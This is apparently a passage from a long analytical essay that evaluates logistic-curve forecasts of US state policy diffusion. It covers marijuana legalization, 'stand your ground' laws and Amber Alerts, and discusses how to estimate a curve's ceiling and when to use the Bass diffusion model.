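The five-year window in these backtests is centered on the true date, so it always contains the outcome. The probability a forecast assigns to that window can be used to compare forecasts for the same policy, but not to check whether forecast ranges contain the outcome as often as they should. To check that, a forecaster would set the ranges beforehand, such as the middle 80% of each distribution, and count how many outcomes fall inside. With only two policies, that count would barely distinguish a good method from a poor one.

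Connor and Clauset could have tested forecasts for many more policies. Their data included both state adoption dates and the year of national action for 81 policies. The number of states that had adopted a policy by the time of national action was spread almost evenly from 1 to 49, so more than 70 of the policies must have passed five states by then. The introduction to their paper mentions high accuracy "across several well-known policies", but the results cover only two. They describe same-sex marriage as a useful test case because it spread relatively fast. Fast policies are easier for this method to forecast because they lack the long flat start that lowered the growth rate for "stand your ground" laws.

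The more serious limitation is that both backtested policies became national. The method always returns a date, so it would also have returned dates for the 89 policies in the data that had not become national by 2018. Some of those dates would still be in the future, but many would have passed, and each of those would be a false alarm. The two published backtests don't measure how common such false alarms are. A forecaster applying the method to a new policy most needs that rate, because they don't know whether the policy will become national.

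The tests also relied on some hindsight. Connor and Clauset drew thresholds from their full list of national policies, which includes same-sex marriage and the methamphetamine laws themselves, along with five health policies that became national through the Affordable Care Act in 2010. A forecaster in 2009 could not have known those thresholds. This probably made little difference, because the list is long and evenly spread. Connor and Clauset also settled the details of the method, such as the amount of noise in the bootstrap, when they already knew both outcomes, and the effect of this is harder to measure.

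The backtests also don't compare the method with a simpler rule. One such rule, which needs no curve or threshold, is to list how long each of the other national policies took to go from its fifth adoption to national action, and use that list as the forecast. If the logistic method put more probability on the right years than this rule did across seventy policies, there would be a good case for fitting the curve. Without that comparison, the backtests support only the weaker claim that the method put the date in roughly the right decade for two policies that did become national.

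### The forecasts of October 2014

Pacific Standard's 2014 article forecast that same-sex marriage would become legal nationwide in 2016. It also applied the marriage curve to recreational marijuana and forecast that the thirtieth state would legalize it in 2025, or in 2021 if legalization spread 1.5 times as fast.

The Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, six months before the forecast year began. That is a good result, but the forecast was not hard by the time it was made. A few weeks before the article appeared, the Court had let several lower-court rulings stand. As the article explained, this raised the number of states with same-sex marriage from 19 to 24 and set the stage for 30, the threshold Warner and Clauset were using. A well-informed reader with no model might also have guessed 2015 or 2016.

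Both marijuana dates were wrong. Eighteen states had legalized by the end of 2021 and 24 by the end of 2025.

The borrowed curve was more accurate than those misses suggest, at least for a while. Same-sex marriage took a little over ten years to reach 24 states, and marijuana legalization took eleven, from November 2012 to November 2023. That is impressive for a forecast made when only two states had acted. The two policies diverged only after that point, when same-sex marriage gained more states through federal court rulings that had no equivalent for marijuana. Because the upper part of the curve that Warner and Clauset borrowed was largely the result of those rulings, it gave little indication of what state voters and legislatures would do with a different policy.

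The faster version, which predicted quicker spread because marijuana had greater public support, was less accurate throughout. Support for legalization rose from 48% in 2012 to 70% in 2023, then fell to 64% in 2025, according to Gallup figures in Pew Research Center's *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (2026). Legalization still spread no faster than same-sex marriage had.

The article included general caveats about politics being messier than models, but it predicted that marijuana would follow the pattern and said there was "little reason to expect otherwise." It gave single years without probabilities, so its forecasts can only be scored as right or wrong. The Santa Fe Institute's summary said the federal government was likely to "take a stance" by 2025, which is hard to score because a government can take a stance without changing the law.

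### Marijuana since 2018

Connor and Clauset's 2018 forecasts are easier to score because they are distributions. They made one from the first five states to legalize recreational marijuana and another from all nine that had done so by July 2018:

| | First five states | All nine states |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest year of national legalization | 2021 (9.7%) | 2023 (10.5%) |
| Median | 2023 | 2023 |
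| By the end of 2022 | 42% | 35.7% |
| After 2028 | 26% | 28.2% |

The nine-state figures are slightly inconsistent. Adding 10.5% for 2023 to the 35.7% gives 46.2%, which would put the median in 2024. Perhaps the 35.7% leaves out runs whose dates fell before 2018. The discrepancy is too small to affect the scoring.

The number of states that have legalized recreational marijuana has stopped at 24. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, reported in early 2026 that the count had not changed since Ohio's vote in November 2023. Pew also counted 24 states, plus the District of Columbia, in May 2026. *Results are in* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the November 2026 elections brought little movement on legalization.

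The next table compares the actual state counts since 2018 with two extrapolations from July of that year. One is the logistic curve fitted earlier by hand, with a growth rate of 0.30 and a ceiling of fifty states. The other is a straight line that continues the average pace from 2012 to 2018, about 1.2 states a year. The actual counts up to 2023 come from Ballotpedia's dates.

| End of year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
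|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, actual (2026 as of December) | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Logistic curve | 13 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 34 | 37 |
| Straight line | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

The logistic curve did well for five years, never running more than three states too high, while the straight line fell to nine states below the actual count. The logistic forecast would still have looked successful at the end of 2023. But adoption stopped while the curve kept rising, and by 2025 the straight line was closer. By 2026 the curve was 13 states too high.

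Bad luck explains only a little of the shortfall. Florida's 2024 measure won a majority but not the 60% the state requires, according to Ohio State University's *Drugs on the Ballot*. Voters in North Dakota and South Dakota rejected their measures in the same election. If all three had passed, the total would have been 27, still three below the curve. The shortfall remained in 2026, when Florida's new initiative did not get enough signatures and New Hampshire's House did not take up a proposed amendment.

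Under the logistic equation, a pause this long should almost never happen. With 24 adopters and a growth rate of 0.30, the equation predicts about 3.7 adoptions a year among the other 26 states, or 11 in three years. If states decide independently, the chance of no adoptions in that time is below one in 50,000. Even with a growth rate of 0.12, the lowest rate consistent with the data up to July 2018, the chance is only about 1%. Real adoptions cluster around elections and legislative sessions, so long gaps are more common than this calculation assumes. But these three years included two general elections and three rounds of legislative sessions. A logistic curve with a ceiling of fifty states no longer describes the pattern of adoptions.

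The count also depends on the definition of adoption. South Dakota's voters approved legalization in 2020, but the state's supreme court threw the measure out. If ballot victories count even when later overturned, South Dakota is included and the 25th adoption came in November 2023. That is only a few months after the hand-worked fit, counted from the first votes in November 2012, reaches 25 states in mid-2023. If only laws in force count, there has not yet been a 25th adoption.

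In November 2026, Massachusetts became the first state to vote on repealing a marijuana legalization measure that its voters had passed. With over 80% of the votes counted, the repeal was losing by about three to one, according to *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026) by NORML, a group that campaigns for legal marijuana. The proposal would have ended legal sales and home growing but kept possession of up to an ounce free of penalties. Connor and Clauset counted Vermont as having legalized marijuana when its law allowed possession but not sales, so by the same standard Massachusetts might still have counted even if the repeal had passed.

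A 25th state could legalize marijuana soon. Democrats won the Pennsylvania Senate and the Wisconsin legislature in November 2026, and NORML's *Election Results Raise Hopes for State Marijuana Policy Reforms* (2026) lists both states among those where the chances of legalization improved. If either legalizes in 2027, the hand-worked fit will have been about four years early, but the date will still fall within the wider range of 2021 to 2030 estimated from technology growth rates.

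### Does the April 2026 order count?

In April 2026 the federal government changed its treatment of marijuana, so we need to decide what would satisfy Connor and Clauset's forecast. Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and is for drugs with no accepted medical use. Schedule III includes ketamine and anabolic steroids. On April 23 the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana products from Schedule I to Schedule III if the Food and Drug Administration has approved them or a state medical marijuana license covers them. By the end of October the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had begun approving more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026).

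The order did not affect recreational marijuana, which was the subject of the forecast. In May, Pew still described marijuana as illegal under federal law. The Justice Department also opened a separate hearing, starting on June 29, on whether to move all marijuana to Schedule III. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* lists transcripts for eleven days of the hearing. Both sides had filed their final briefs by November 6, but the judge had not yet decided (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). Even a decision in favor would not legalize marijuana nationally, because selling a Schedule III drug for recreational use is still a federal crime.

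The order comes closer to national action on a different policy, medical marijuana, which 39 states allow by Ohio State University's count. But it recognizes licenses that states have already issued and does not cover residents of Idaho and Kansas, which allow neither medical nor recreational use. National action would include them.

A generous scorer might still count the order and say that Connor and Clauset's median was three years early. They never specified which federal act would count. This hardly mattered for old policies, because they could classify the outcome afterward, but an advance forecast needs the definition first. Without it, people can argue about whether the event has happened, and those who like the forecast will tend to say it has.

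### "Stand your ground" laws

Connor and Clauset's other advance forecast was for a national "stand your ground" law. Using the first five states to adopt such laws, they got a median year of 2025, with a 38.7% probability for 2018 to 2022 and 42.4% for 2028 or later. Using all 25 states that had such laws by 2018, they got a median of 2023, with probabilities of 41.8% and 30.9% for the same periods.

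No federal stand-your-ground law has followed. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, writes in *Stand Your Ground Laws* that only state laws, court decisions and jury instructions address the policy. It counts 30 states with statutes and eight more where courts have removed the duty to retreat in public. Everytown for Gun Safety, another such group, counts 29 statutes and leaves out West Virginia.

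If Connor and Clauset's count of 25 states and Giffords' count of 30 are based on similar definitions, the policy has gained about five states in eight years. Arkansas, North Dakota and South Dakota all changed their laws in 2021. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 50 states, this gain implies a growth rate of about 0.05 per year, and it started at the curve's midpoint, where adoption should be fastest. At a rate of 0.20, which would be slow compared with marijuana's early years, the total would now be above 40.

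The forecast also depended heavily on the date chosen for the policy's start. The fits that stretched past 2050 came from the eleven-year gap after Utah's 1994 law, which some lists omit. Hernández (2025), in *Stand-your-ground laws linked to higher homicide rates, new report finds*, calls Florida's 2005 law the first of its kind. Starting the record with Florida removes the gap and the fits it produced. Counting court decisions moves the start earlier, since the California cases that Giffords cites go back to 1882.

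Someone compiling the data could defend any of these three starting points. Neither the threshold draws nor the resampling varies the starting point, so the published range is too narrow for a policy defined this loosely.

The assumption that national action will come is also weaker here than for marijuana. Federal law already bans marijuana, so Congress or the executive branch has something to change. State courts handle self-defense in ordinary homicide cases under state law, and it isn't obvious what a federal statute would do. Connor and Clauset's method can't account for this difference.

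### Scoring forecasts that are still open

A forecast's median is the date with half the probability on either side, so half of all outcomes will arrive later even if the forecaster's ranges are exactly right. The 2018 forecasts are therefore not necessarily wrong just because their medians have passed. If the outcomes for marijuana and "stand your ground" laws are independent, both will arrive after their medians a quarter of the time. The versions made from different numbers of states aren't additional tests, because they concern the same two outcomes.

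The more useful number is how much probability each forecast left for dates after 2026. Connor and Clauset don't report it, but spreading the probability evenly between the figures they do report gives an estimate:

| Forecast of national action | Median | Probability left for 2027 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, first five states | 2023 | about 36% |
| Marijuana, all nine | 2023 | about 37% |
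| "Stand your ground", first five states | 2025 | about 46% |
| "Stand your ground", all 25 | 2023 | about 36% |

According to the forecasts, the present situation was somewhat less likely than not, but it isn't surprising. National legalization of marijuana in 2028 would fall well inside the range that Connor and Clauset published.

All of these percentages assume that national action comes eventually. Dropping that assumption gives a better forecast of what has happened so far. The five-state marijuana forecast gave a 64% chance of national action by the end of 2026. Multiplying that by the crude base rate of 48% lowers the chance to 31%. Almost any base rate below 100% would have improved the score. Connor and Clauset already had the 48% figure in 2018, from the first part of the same paper.

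Each further year without national action will count more heavily against the marijuana forecasts, which gave only a 26% to 28% chance of no action by the end of 2028. The "stand your ground" forecast from all 25 states has a firmer limit, because none of its dates fall after 2043. A forecast of this kind can remain defensible for decades while being of little use, so it helps to check the curve against the yearly count of states too. For marijuana, that check gave a clear warning by the end of 2024, when the curve was six states too high but the forecast of national action still looked only a year late.

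All of these tests concern four policies spreading among the fifty US states under one federal government. The forecasts were meant to predict when national action would come, or when adoption would reach a threshold chosen to represent it. Countries have no government above them that can extend a policy to all of them at once, so a forecast for countries would have to be judged on the number of adopters alone. Marijuana is the only one of the four policies that was followed closely on that measure, and its curve was accurate for five years and then failed.

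## Can early adoptions show how far a policy will spread?

Before a policy reaches the midpoint of its curve, its adoptions show fairly well how fast it is spreading but very little about where it will stop. The pace of adoption is rP(1 − P/K), and the ceiling K affects only the last factor. That factor is close to one while P is small compared with K, so different ceilings produce nearly the same early curve. Connor and Clauset assume that K is fifty states rather than estimating it.

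### Why the ceiling hardly affects the early curve

The pace of adoption expands to rP − (r/K)P², so the ceiling, K, affects only the second term. Suppose five of the fifty states have adopted a policy and r is 0.30. The first term gives 1.5 adoptions a year. The second subtracts 0.15 if the ceiling is fifty states and 0.30 if it is 25. The difference is 0.15 adoptions a year, so a forecaster would have to notice one missing adoption in about seven years to tell the two ceilings apart.

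Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) make the same point about S-curves in general in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They cite an analysis in which the early part of a growth curve depends strongly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling, while the late part depends strongly on the ceiling and hardly at all on the growth rate.

Three exact points are enough to calculate the ceiling of a curve known to be logistic, but with real adoptions the calculated ceiling depends on which three are used. Two states had legalized recreational marijuana by the end of 2012, four by the end of 2014 and eight by the end of 2016. The count doubled every two years, which implies no ceiling. The counts for 2014, 2016 and 2018 are four, eight and ten (including Michigan, which voted to legalize in November 2018), and they imply a ceiling of 10.7 states.

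Even perfect data on early adoptions may not show how far a policy will spread, because the spread may not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then start to slow. Curves with very different ceilings follow exactly the same path until the lowest one starts to slow, so no amount of earlier data could distinguish them. A policy might spread this way if its opponents organize only after the willing states have acted.

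### Two ceilings for recreational marijuana

The marijuana series up to July 2018 shows how little the early data constrain the ceiling. With K = 1 and a starting share of 0.04, the best growth rate was 0.30. Setting K to 0.5, a ceiling of 25 states, and repeating the search gives a best rate of about 0.33. In numbers of states, the two curves are:

| Year | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | July 2018 | 2026 |
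|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| Ceiling of 50, r = 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 36.8 |
| Ceiling of 25, r = 0.33 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 22.5 |

The sum of squared errors is about 0.0024 for the higher ceiling and 0.0021 for the lower one. The curves stay within half a state of each other up to 2018 but are 14 states apart by 2026.

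The ceiling of 25 was chosen with hindsight, so the example shows that the early data are ambiguous, not that the lower curve was a better forecast. When the 24th state legalized in 2023, the lower curve was at about 19 states, five too low, while the fifty-state curve was less than three too high. Adoptions rose fairly fast and then stopped suddenly, a pattern that neither curve resembles.

A forecaster in 2018 might also have let the grid search choose the ceiling. With the starting share still at 0.04, the best fit has a ceiling of 13 states, a growth rate of 0.44 and a sum of squared errors of 0.0017. Letting the ceiling vary lowers that sum by less than a third, while a standard test for an added parameter would require a drop of about two-thirds. The improvement in fit was therefore not convincing, even before the count passed 13 in 2020.

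Low estimates like this are common. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), Modis warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make the bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues find that early forecasts tend to put the ceiling near twice the current level and the midpoint close to the date of the forecast. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance from the start.

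A forecaster can tolerate a poor guess at the ceiling when the threshold of interest is low, but the guess matters more as the threshold rises. The two marijuana curves both reach 13 states in 2019, about six months apart. They reach 20 states more than two years apart and 24 states almost seven years apart, and only one ever reaches 30.

### The same problem with populations and technologies

*A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) recounts how the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to US census counts from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population would never exceed 197 million. It passed that number in the 1960s. The error came largely from the curve's symmetry, which makes the ceiling exactly twice the population at which growth is fastest. An asymmetric curve with Pearl's own parameters would have given 317 million for 2020, not far below the actual 331 million.

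Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science*, hold that a forecaster needs data from beyond the midpoint even to estimate how fast a technology is spreading, which would limit the method to technologies that already have more than half their market. In the analysis by Sandberg and colleagues, however, early data do determine the growth rate. The marijuana fits fall between these two positions. The best-fitting growth rate r is 0.30 with a ceiling of 50 states and 0.44 with a ceiling of 13, so the estimated speed depends partly on the ceiling.

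*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) tests this problem on home solar panels by repeatedly refitting a logistic curve, each time removing more of the latest months. The estimates stabilized only when the data included the peak in monthly adoption, which is the curve's midpoint. Fits to the running total were steadier than fits to the monthly figures but took longer to approach the final values. That is a drawback for policy forecasts, which usually rely on running totals.

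The ceiling becomes easy to estimate once the data cover most of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the cumulative output of conventional US oil wells. With data covering 85% of the curve, the 95% range for the ceiling extends only 2.8% either side of the estimate, but only 15% of the growth is left to forecast. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) describes this as a general trade-off, in which early fits are too uncertain to be useful and little remains to be predicted by the time fits are reliable.

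Some forecasters therefore assume several ceilings instead of estimating one. In *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology*, Florio, Bastianin and Castelnovo (2018) forecast when the market for particle accelerators would mature. About 42,200 machines existed in 2014, but nobody knew how many the world would eventually want. They drew four logistic curves, each assuming that the 2014 stock met a different share of eventual demand. The market would be 95% full by 2032 if that share was 90%, or by 2046 if it was 60%.

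The curve with a 60% ceiling fitted the past best, but that was the highest ceiling tested, and a higher one might have fitted better. Even with 46 years of data, the choice of ceiling moved the date by 14 years. A policy forecaster often has fewer than ten years of data and at most fifty possible adopters.

### Policies that stop short

Fifty states is a poor default for the ceiling, because the average policy in the large database of state laws had only 24 adopters. That figure is not an estimate of the average ceiling, since some of the policies were still spreading when the data ended and national action may have cut others short.

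Published research can give the opposite impression because it overrepresents widely adopted policies, a problem Mallinson and Jansa call "pro-innovation bias". A forecaster looking for precedents in past studies will find many policies that started slowly and then spread almost everywhere, but few that started the same way and stopped at twelve states.

Mallinson and Jansa also examined how much an explanation of a policy's spread changes as more states adopt it. For each of 83 policies that began spreading in 1964 or later and reached at least 42 states, they fitted an event history model of the states' yearly chances of adopting. They started with data covering roughly the first five adoptions, then refitted the model each time they extended the data to the next year with an adoption, until they had used the whole record.

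The estimated influence of neighboring states varied widely until about 20 states had adopted a policy, and it sometimes changed sign. Its statistical significance could remain unstable much longer. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the neighbor effect was not significant with 30 adopters, became significant soon afterward, was not significant with 40, and was significant again with 48. For anti-hazing laws, ideological similarity to earlier adopters was significant only when there were between 16 and 19 adopters.

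Only 22 of the 83 policies ever had a significant neighbor effect, and with so many tests some of those results are probably due to chance. A different type of event history model gave similar results.

These results count against estimating a policy's ceiling by working out from the first ten adopters what kind of state adopts it and then counting the states of that kind. They don't measure the error in an estimated ceiling, however. Mallinson and Jansa used one general-purpose model for every policy, and a model tailored to each might have been more stable. All 83 policies also spread to at least 42 states, so the test can't show whether an early model would have identified policies that stall.

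### How a partisan policy can rise fast and stall

In DellaVigna and Kim's 602 policies, the typical yearly chance that a state would adopt a given policy rose from about 3% in the early decades to 5% in the most recent one. To compare party control with other predictors of adoption, DellaVigna and Kim put several kinds of similarity between states on a common scale, so that a larger coefficient means that adoption by similar states is a better predictor. For the 2010s the coefficients were:

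| Earlier adoption by states that are similar in | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Party control, where one party holds the governorship and both chambers | 0.64 |
| Presidential vote | 0.48 |
| Location | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.20 |

Voters' opinions don't seem to account for the effect of party control. When DellaVigna and Kim added measures of policy preferences and of migration between states, the coefficient on party control for the 2000s and 2010s fell only from 0.58 to 0.55.

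A policy that spreads faster can easily have a lower ceiling. Suppose a policy appeals only to one party, which controls 22 states. It starts in one of them and spreads among the 22 at r = 0.60, while the other 28 never adopt it. About 11 states have adopted it after five years and 21 after ten, and then it almost stops spreading. A policy open to all fifty states with r = 0.30 has only 4 adopters after five years and 14 or 15 after ten, but 45 after twenty.

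A curve with a ceiling of fifty states fits the first five years of the partisan policy closely. With the best growth rate, about 0.53, it stays within half a state of the true total, so a forecaster would see nothing wrong. But it predicts 40 states in year ten, nearly twice as many as will ever adopt the policy.

Sandberg and colleagues produce the same effect in a simulated epidemic. They split a population into two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%, and vary each group's immunity and incubation period. Under two quite different combinations of these settings, case counts are identical for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Early cases come mostly from one group, so they contain almost no information about the other. In the partisan example, the first ten adopters likewise give no information about the 28 states that will refuse.

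The historical evidence for this pattern is suggestive. The number of laws with 11 to 20 adopters after ten years has grown recently, which fits the pattern, and DellaVigna and Kim note that laws with more than 20 adopters are more likely to be bipartisan. But ten-year counts are not final, and some of the laws with 15 adopters may eventually reach 30.

Their main example of a partisan policy, the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion, did keep spreading. The act let states extend Medicaid to more adults, with the federal government paying the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% afterward. A state's Republican vote share predicted very accurately when it would adopt the expansion, even though Republican states had more residents who stood to benefit. Forty states had nonetheless adopted it by the end of 2023, several of them after voters approved it. Partisanship delayed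 the expansion's spread more than it limited it, although few state policies come with so much federal money.

Party control of a state can also change. DellaVigna and Kim found that since 1990, when a party has gained full control of a state's government, the state has become about two percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that suits that party. That is a sizable increase on a typical yearly chance of 5%, but party control alone doesn't determine whether a state adopts a policy. A partisan ceiling is therefore better treated as a level where adoption slows sharply and that elections can raise or lower.

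### Choosing a ceiling

One remedy is to set the ceiling, K, from information outside the adoption curve. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets K for electric cars at the total number of passenger cars. The equivalent for a state policy is all fifty states, but the forecaster needs the number of states that would plausibly adopt it.

In 2018, a forecaster could have drawn up several reasonable lists of states that might legalize marijuana. Every state that legalized it before that year had done so by ballot initiative, and 24 states let citizens put laws on the ballot. A list of those 24 would have given the right total but rested on a wrong assumption, because Vermont had already legalized it through its legislature, and New York, Virginia and Minnesota later did the same. A list of states that allow medical marijuana would have been longer, and it now has 39. Choosing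 between such lists takes political judgment, so the forecaster should write down the list and the reason for it before fitting the curve.

A list based on party control goes out of date quickly. DellaVigna and Kim report that two states with the same type of party control in a given year have only a 50% to 80% chance of still matching four years later. Similarity in presidential vote lasts somewhat longer.

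Another remedy is to report several ceilings side by side, as Florio and colleagues did. For the marijuana data up to July 2018, four ceilings give:

| Ceiling, in states | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best growth rate | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |
| 25th state | never | spring 2025 | early 2023 | mid-2022 |
| States in 2026 | 22 | 26 | 32 | 37 |

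Fitting curves with several ceilings shows the uncertainty better than a single curve does, and it would have shown readers in 2018 that the policy might never reach a 25th state. But it doesn't give the probability of that outcome. If the forecaster weights the four ceilings equally, the chance of ever reaching a 25th state is 75%, and that figure depends entirely on which ceilings the forecaster chose. Better weights would come from the final totals of comparable past policies, including the ones that failed to spread.

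The remaining option is to wait until the policy has passed its midpoint and then estimate the ceiling, K. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from epidemic forecasting that predictions become reliable once the total exceeds a third of the ceiling. But using this rule requires already knowing the ceiling. Nine states legalizing marijuana would meet the threshold if the ceiling were 24, the number that have legalized it so far, but not if it were all 50.

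Marijuana also shows that waiting may not help. Holding the start at two states and letting the fit choose both r and K gives these ceilings at different dates:

| Data up to | July 2018 | End of 2021 | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that had legalized | 9 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Best-fitting ceiling, in states | 13 | 36 | 43 | 28 |

If 24 is the final total, the count passed the midpoint of 12 states in 2020. The estimated ceiling peaked at 43 three years later, just as adoption stopped. The advice to wait for the midpoint assumes that adoption will slow as gradually as it sped up. A logistic curve can't level off abruptly, so even after three years without a new state, the best-fitting ceiling is still four states above the count.

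Models that allow for permanent non-adopters don't remove the difficulty. Mallinson and Jansa think these models are most useful once adoption has leveled off, but that it is hard to predict when that will happen. A pause can also be temporary. Their example is right-to-work laws, which bar contracts that require workers to pay union fees. These laws spread to some states, stalled and later began spreading again, so a ceiling estimated during the stall would have been too low.

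## Which policies do not follow the logistic curve, and what models suit them?

Some policies spread in ways that a logistic curve can't fit, whatever its growth rate or ceiling. Many states may act at once because of a shared event or an offer of federal money. States may suddenly start copying each other faster, so that most adoptions happen within a year or two. Or states may adopt a law and later repeal it. A forecaster can add a term for outside influence to the equation, use a curve with a different shape, or model each state's decision instead of fitting a single curve.

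### Adding an outside push

The mixed model of outside influence and copying has a standard form, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe sales of new household goods. Applied to states, with a ceiling of 1, it is

dP/dt = (p + qP)(1 − P)

The first bracket is the yearly rate at which each remaining state adopts the policy. Its constant part, p, measures outside influence, and qP measures imitation, which grows with the share of adopters. The full equation becomes the logistic equation with growth rate q when p is zero, and includes only outside influence when q is zero.

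The ratio (p + qP)/(1 − P) grows exponentially at the rate p + q. If C is its value at the start, the curve is

P(t) = (C·e^((p+q)t) − p) / (C·e^((p+q)t) + q)

The table shows how many of fifty states adopt when one state starts and q is 0.30:

| Years since first adoption | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (logistic) | 1 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 32.4 | 44.6 |
| p = 0.01 | 1 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 26.6 | 42.3 | 48.1 |
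| p = 0.05 | 1 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 42.0 | 48.4 | 49.7 |
| p = 0.30 | 1 | 27.6 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Even a p of 0.01 adds about half an adoption a year at the start, because it applies to all 49 states that have not yet adopted. Copying the one adopter adds only 0.29. A larger p removes the slow start. The pace of adoption peaks when the share of adopters reaches 1/2 − p/(2q), so the peak comes earlier as p rises. If p is at least as large as q, the pace falls from the start and the curve is no longer an S.

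Medicaid comes close to the extreme case, as 26 states adopted it in its first year. If q is zero, that first-year count implies a p of −ln(24/50), or 0.73, which gives 38 states after two years and 47 after four, close to the actual totals.

To look for an outside push, a forecaster can divide each year's new adoptions by the number of states that had not yet adopted, and plot the result against the share of states that had. Logistic growth gives a roughly straight line through the origin, while an outside push makes the line start above zero, at p. The first two values for Medicaid are 52% and 46%, so the line is nearly flat.

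### Amber Alerts and shocks that come late

Amber Alert plans spread to all fifty states in less than six years. Nevada AMBER Alert's *AMBER Alert History* dates the first statewide plan, Oklahoma's, to September 1999, and the Office of Justice Programs' *AMBER Alert Plans in Place in All 50 States* (2005) reports that Hawaii completed the fifty in February 2005. The last column below is calculated from Nevada's chronology and shows how fast the log-odds of adoption rose:

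| Period | States at start | States at end | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 to end of 2001 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 |
| January to July 2002 | 4 | 13 | 2.4 |
| August to December 2002 | 13 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 2003 | 32 | 47 | 2.2 |

If adoption followed a logistic curve, the growth rate would be the same in every row. A logistic curve with r = 0.72 fits the yearly totals available at the end of 2001 (one, two and four states) almost perfectly. It predicts 25 states with plans in spring 2005, but all fifty had them by then.

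National publicity and support for AMBER Alert plans reached every state at about the same time. In October 2001 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit, launched a national campaign for the plans and offered free training kits. On August 1, 2002, a kidnapper took two girls at gunpoint in California, and they were rescued after a worker who had seen the alert spotted the vehicle. News coverage of child abductions was heavy that summer. If the growth rate of early 2002 had continued, about 24 states would have had plans by December, but 32 did. President Bush called for a national program in October 2002. A federal law established a national coordinator in April 2003, too late to have prompted most states' plans, since 32 already had them before 2003.

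Yet Boushey's estimates, with p at zero and q at 3.0, make the Amber Alert look like pure imitation. This is because the Bass model holds p constant from the first day. Only four states had plans after more than two years, so p had to be close to zero, and only a high q could fit the later surge. A p of zero is therefore evidence against a steady outside push, but not against a sudden one partway through. The 2005 burst of methamphetamine laws poses the same problem.

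Letting p jump in August 2002 would describe the history better, but it would not have helped anyone forecasting in 2001, who could not have known the jump was coming.

### Boushey's estimates for 81 policies

Boushey expected policies to spread in three ways. States may adopt gradually as they study one another's results, rapidly as they copy a popular law without waiting for results, or almost immediately in response to a common shock. Epidemiologists similarly distinguish between illnesses that pass from person to person and outbreaks among people who ate the same contaminated food. Rapid copying can happen without federal involvement. Boushey gives the example of child abuse reporting laws, which spread after advocacy groups and professional networks circulated a model law.

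Each of the 81 policies had at least ten adopters before 2009. For each policy, Boushey estimated p, q and the ceiling together by nonlinear least squares, using the number of new adoptions in each period instead of the running total.

Across the policies, p averaged 0.02 and ranged from 0 to 0.31. The average q was 1.03, with a range from 0.03 to 4.75. With no outside influence, those two extremes of q would take a policy from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 146 years and 11 months respectively. Boushey used four policies as illustrations:

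| Policy | p | q | Estimated ceiling, in states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle-helmet laws, 1967–85 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 52.6 |
| Amber Alert, 1999–2006 | 0 | 3.01 | 47.6 |
| Charter schools, 1991–2004 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 39.3 |
| Restaurant smoking bans, 1981–2000 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 37.3 |

The helmet laws spread with almost no slow start. The estimates for these laws imply that adoption would go from no states to 20 after one year and 39 after two. The estimates for smoking bans are very imprecise. Neither p nor q differs significantly from zero, and the conventional 95% range for the ceiling runs from 13 states to 62.

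Boushey does not report how many of the 81 policies spread gradually, rapidly or almost immediately. But Boushey associates a p above 0.10 with strong outside influence, and since the average p is about 0.02, no more than a quarter of the policies can exceed 0.10. There is no similar cutoff between gradual and rapid imitation.

The averages by subject fit Boushey's expectation that simple, popular laws spread faster than regulation that organized interests oppose. The average q was 1.28 for child welfare and 1.26 for transportation safety, but 0.35 for smoking rules and 0.27 for professional licensing. At these rates, and without outside influence, a child welfare law would go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in a little over three years and a licensing law in about sixteen. But each group contains only three to eight policies, and the differences among the groups were not statistically significant.

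Three policies that Boushey classed as federally driven had an average p of 0.24, far above the overall average. One of them was aid to families with dependent children, and Gray attributed its early burst of adoptions to the Progressive movement. If Boushey's dates are similar to Gray's, the high p for this program reflects a national political movement rather than federal pressure.

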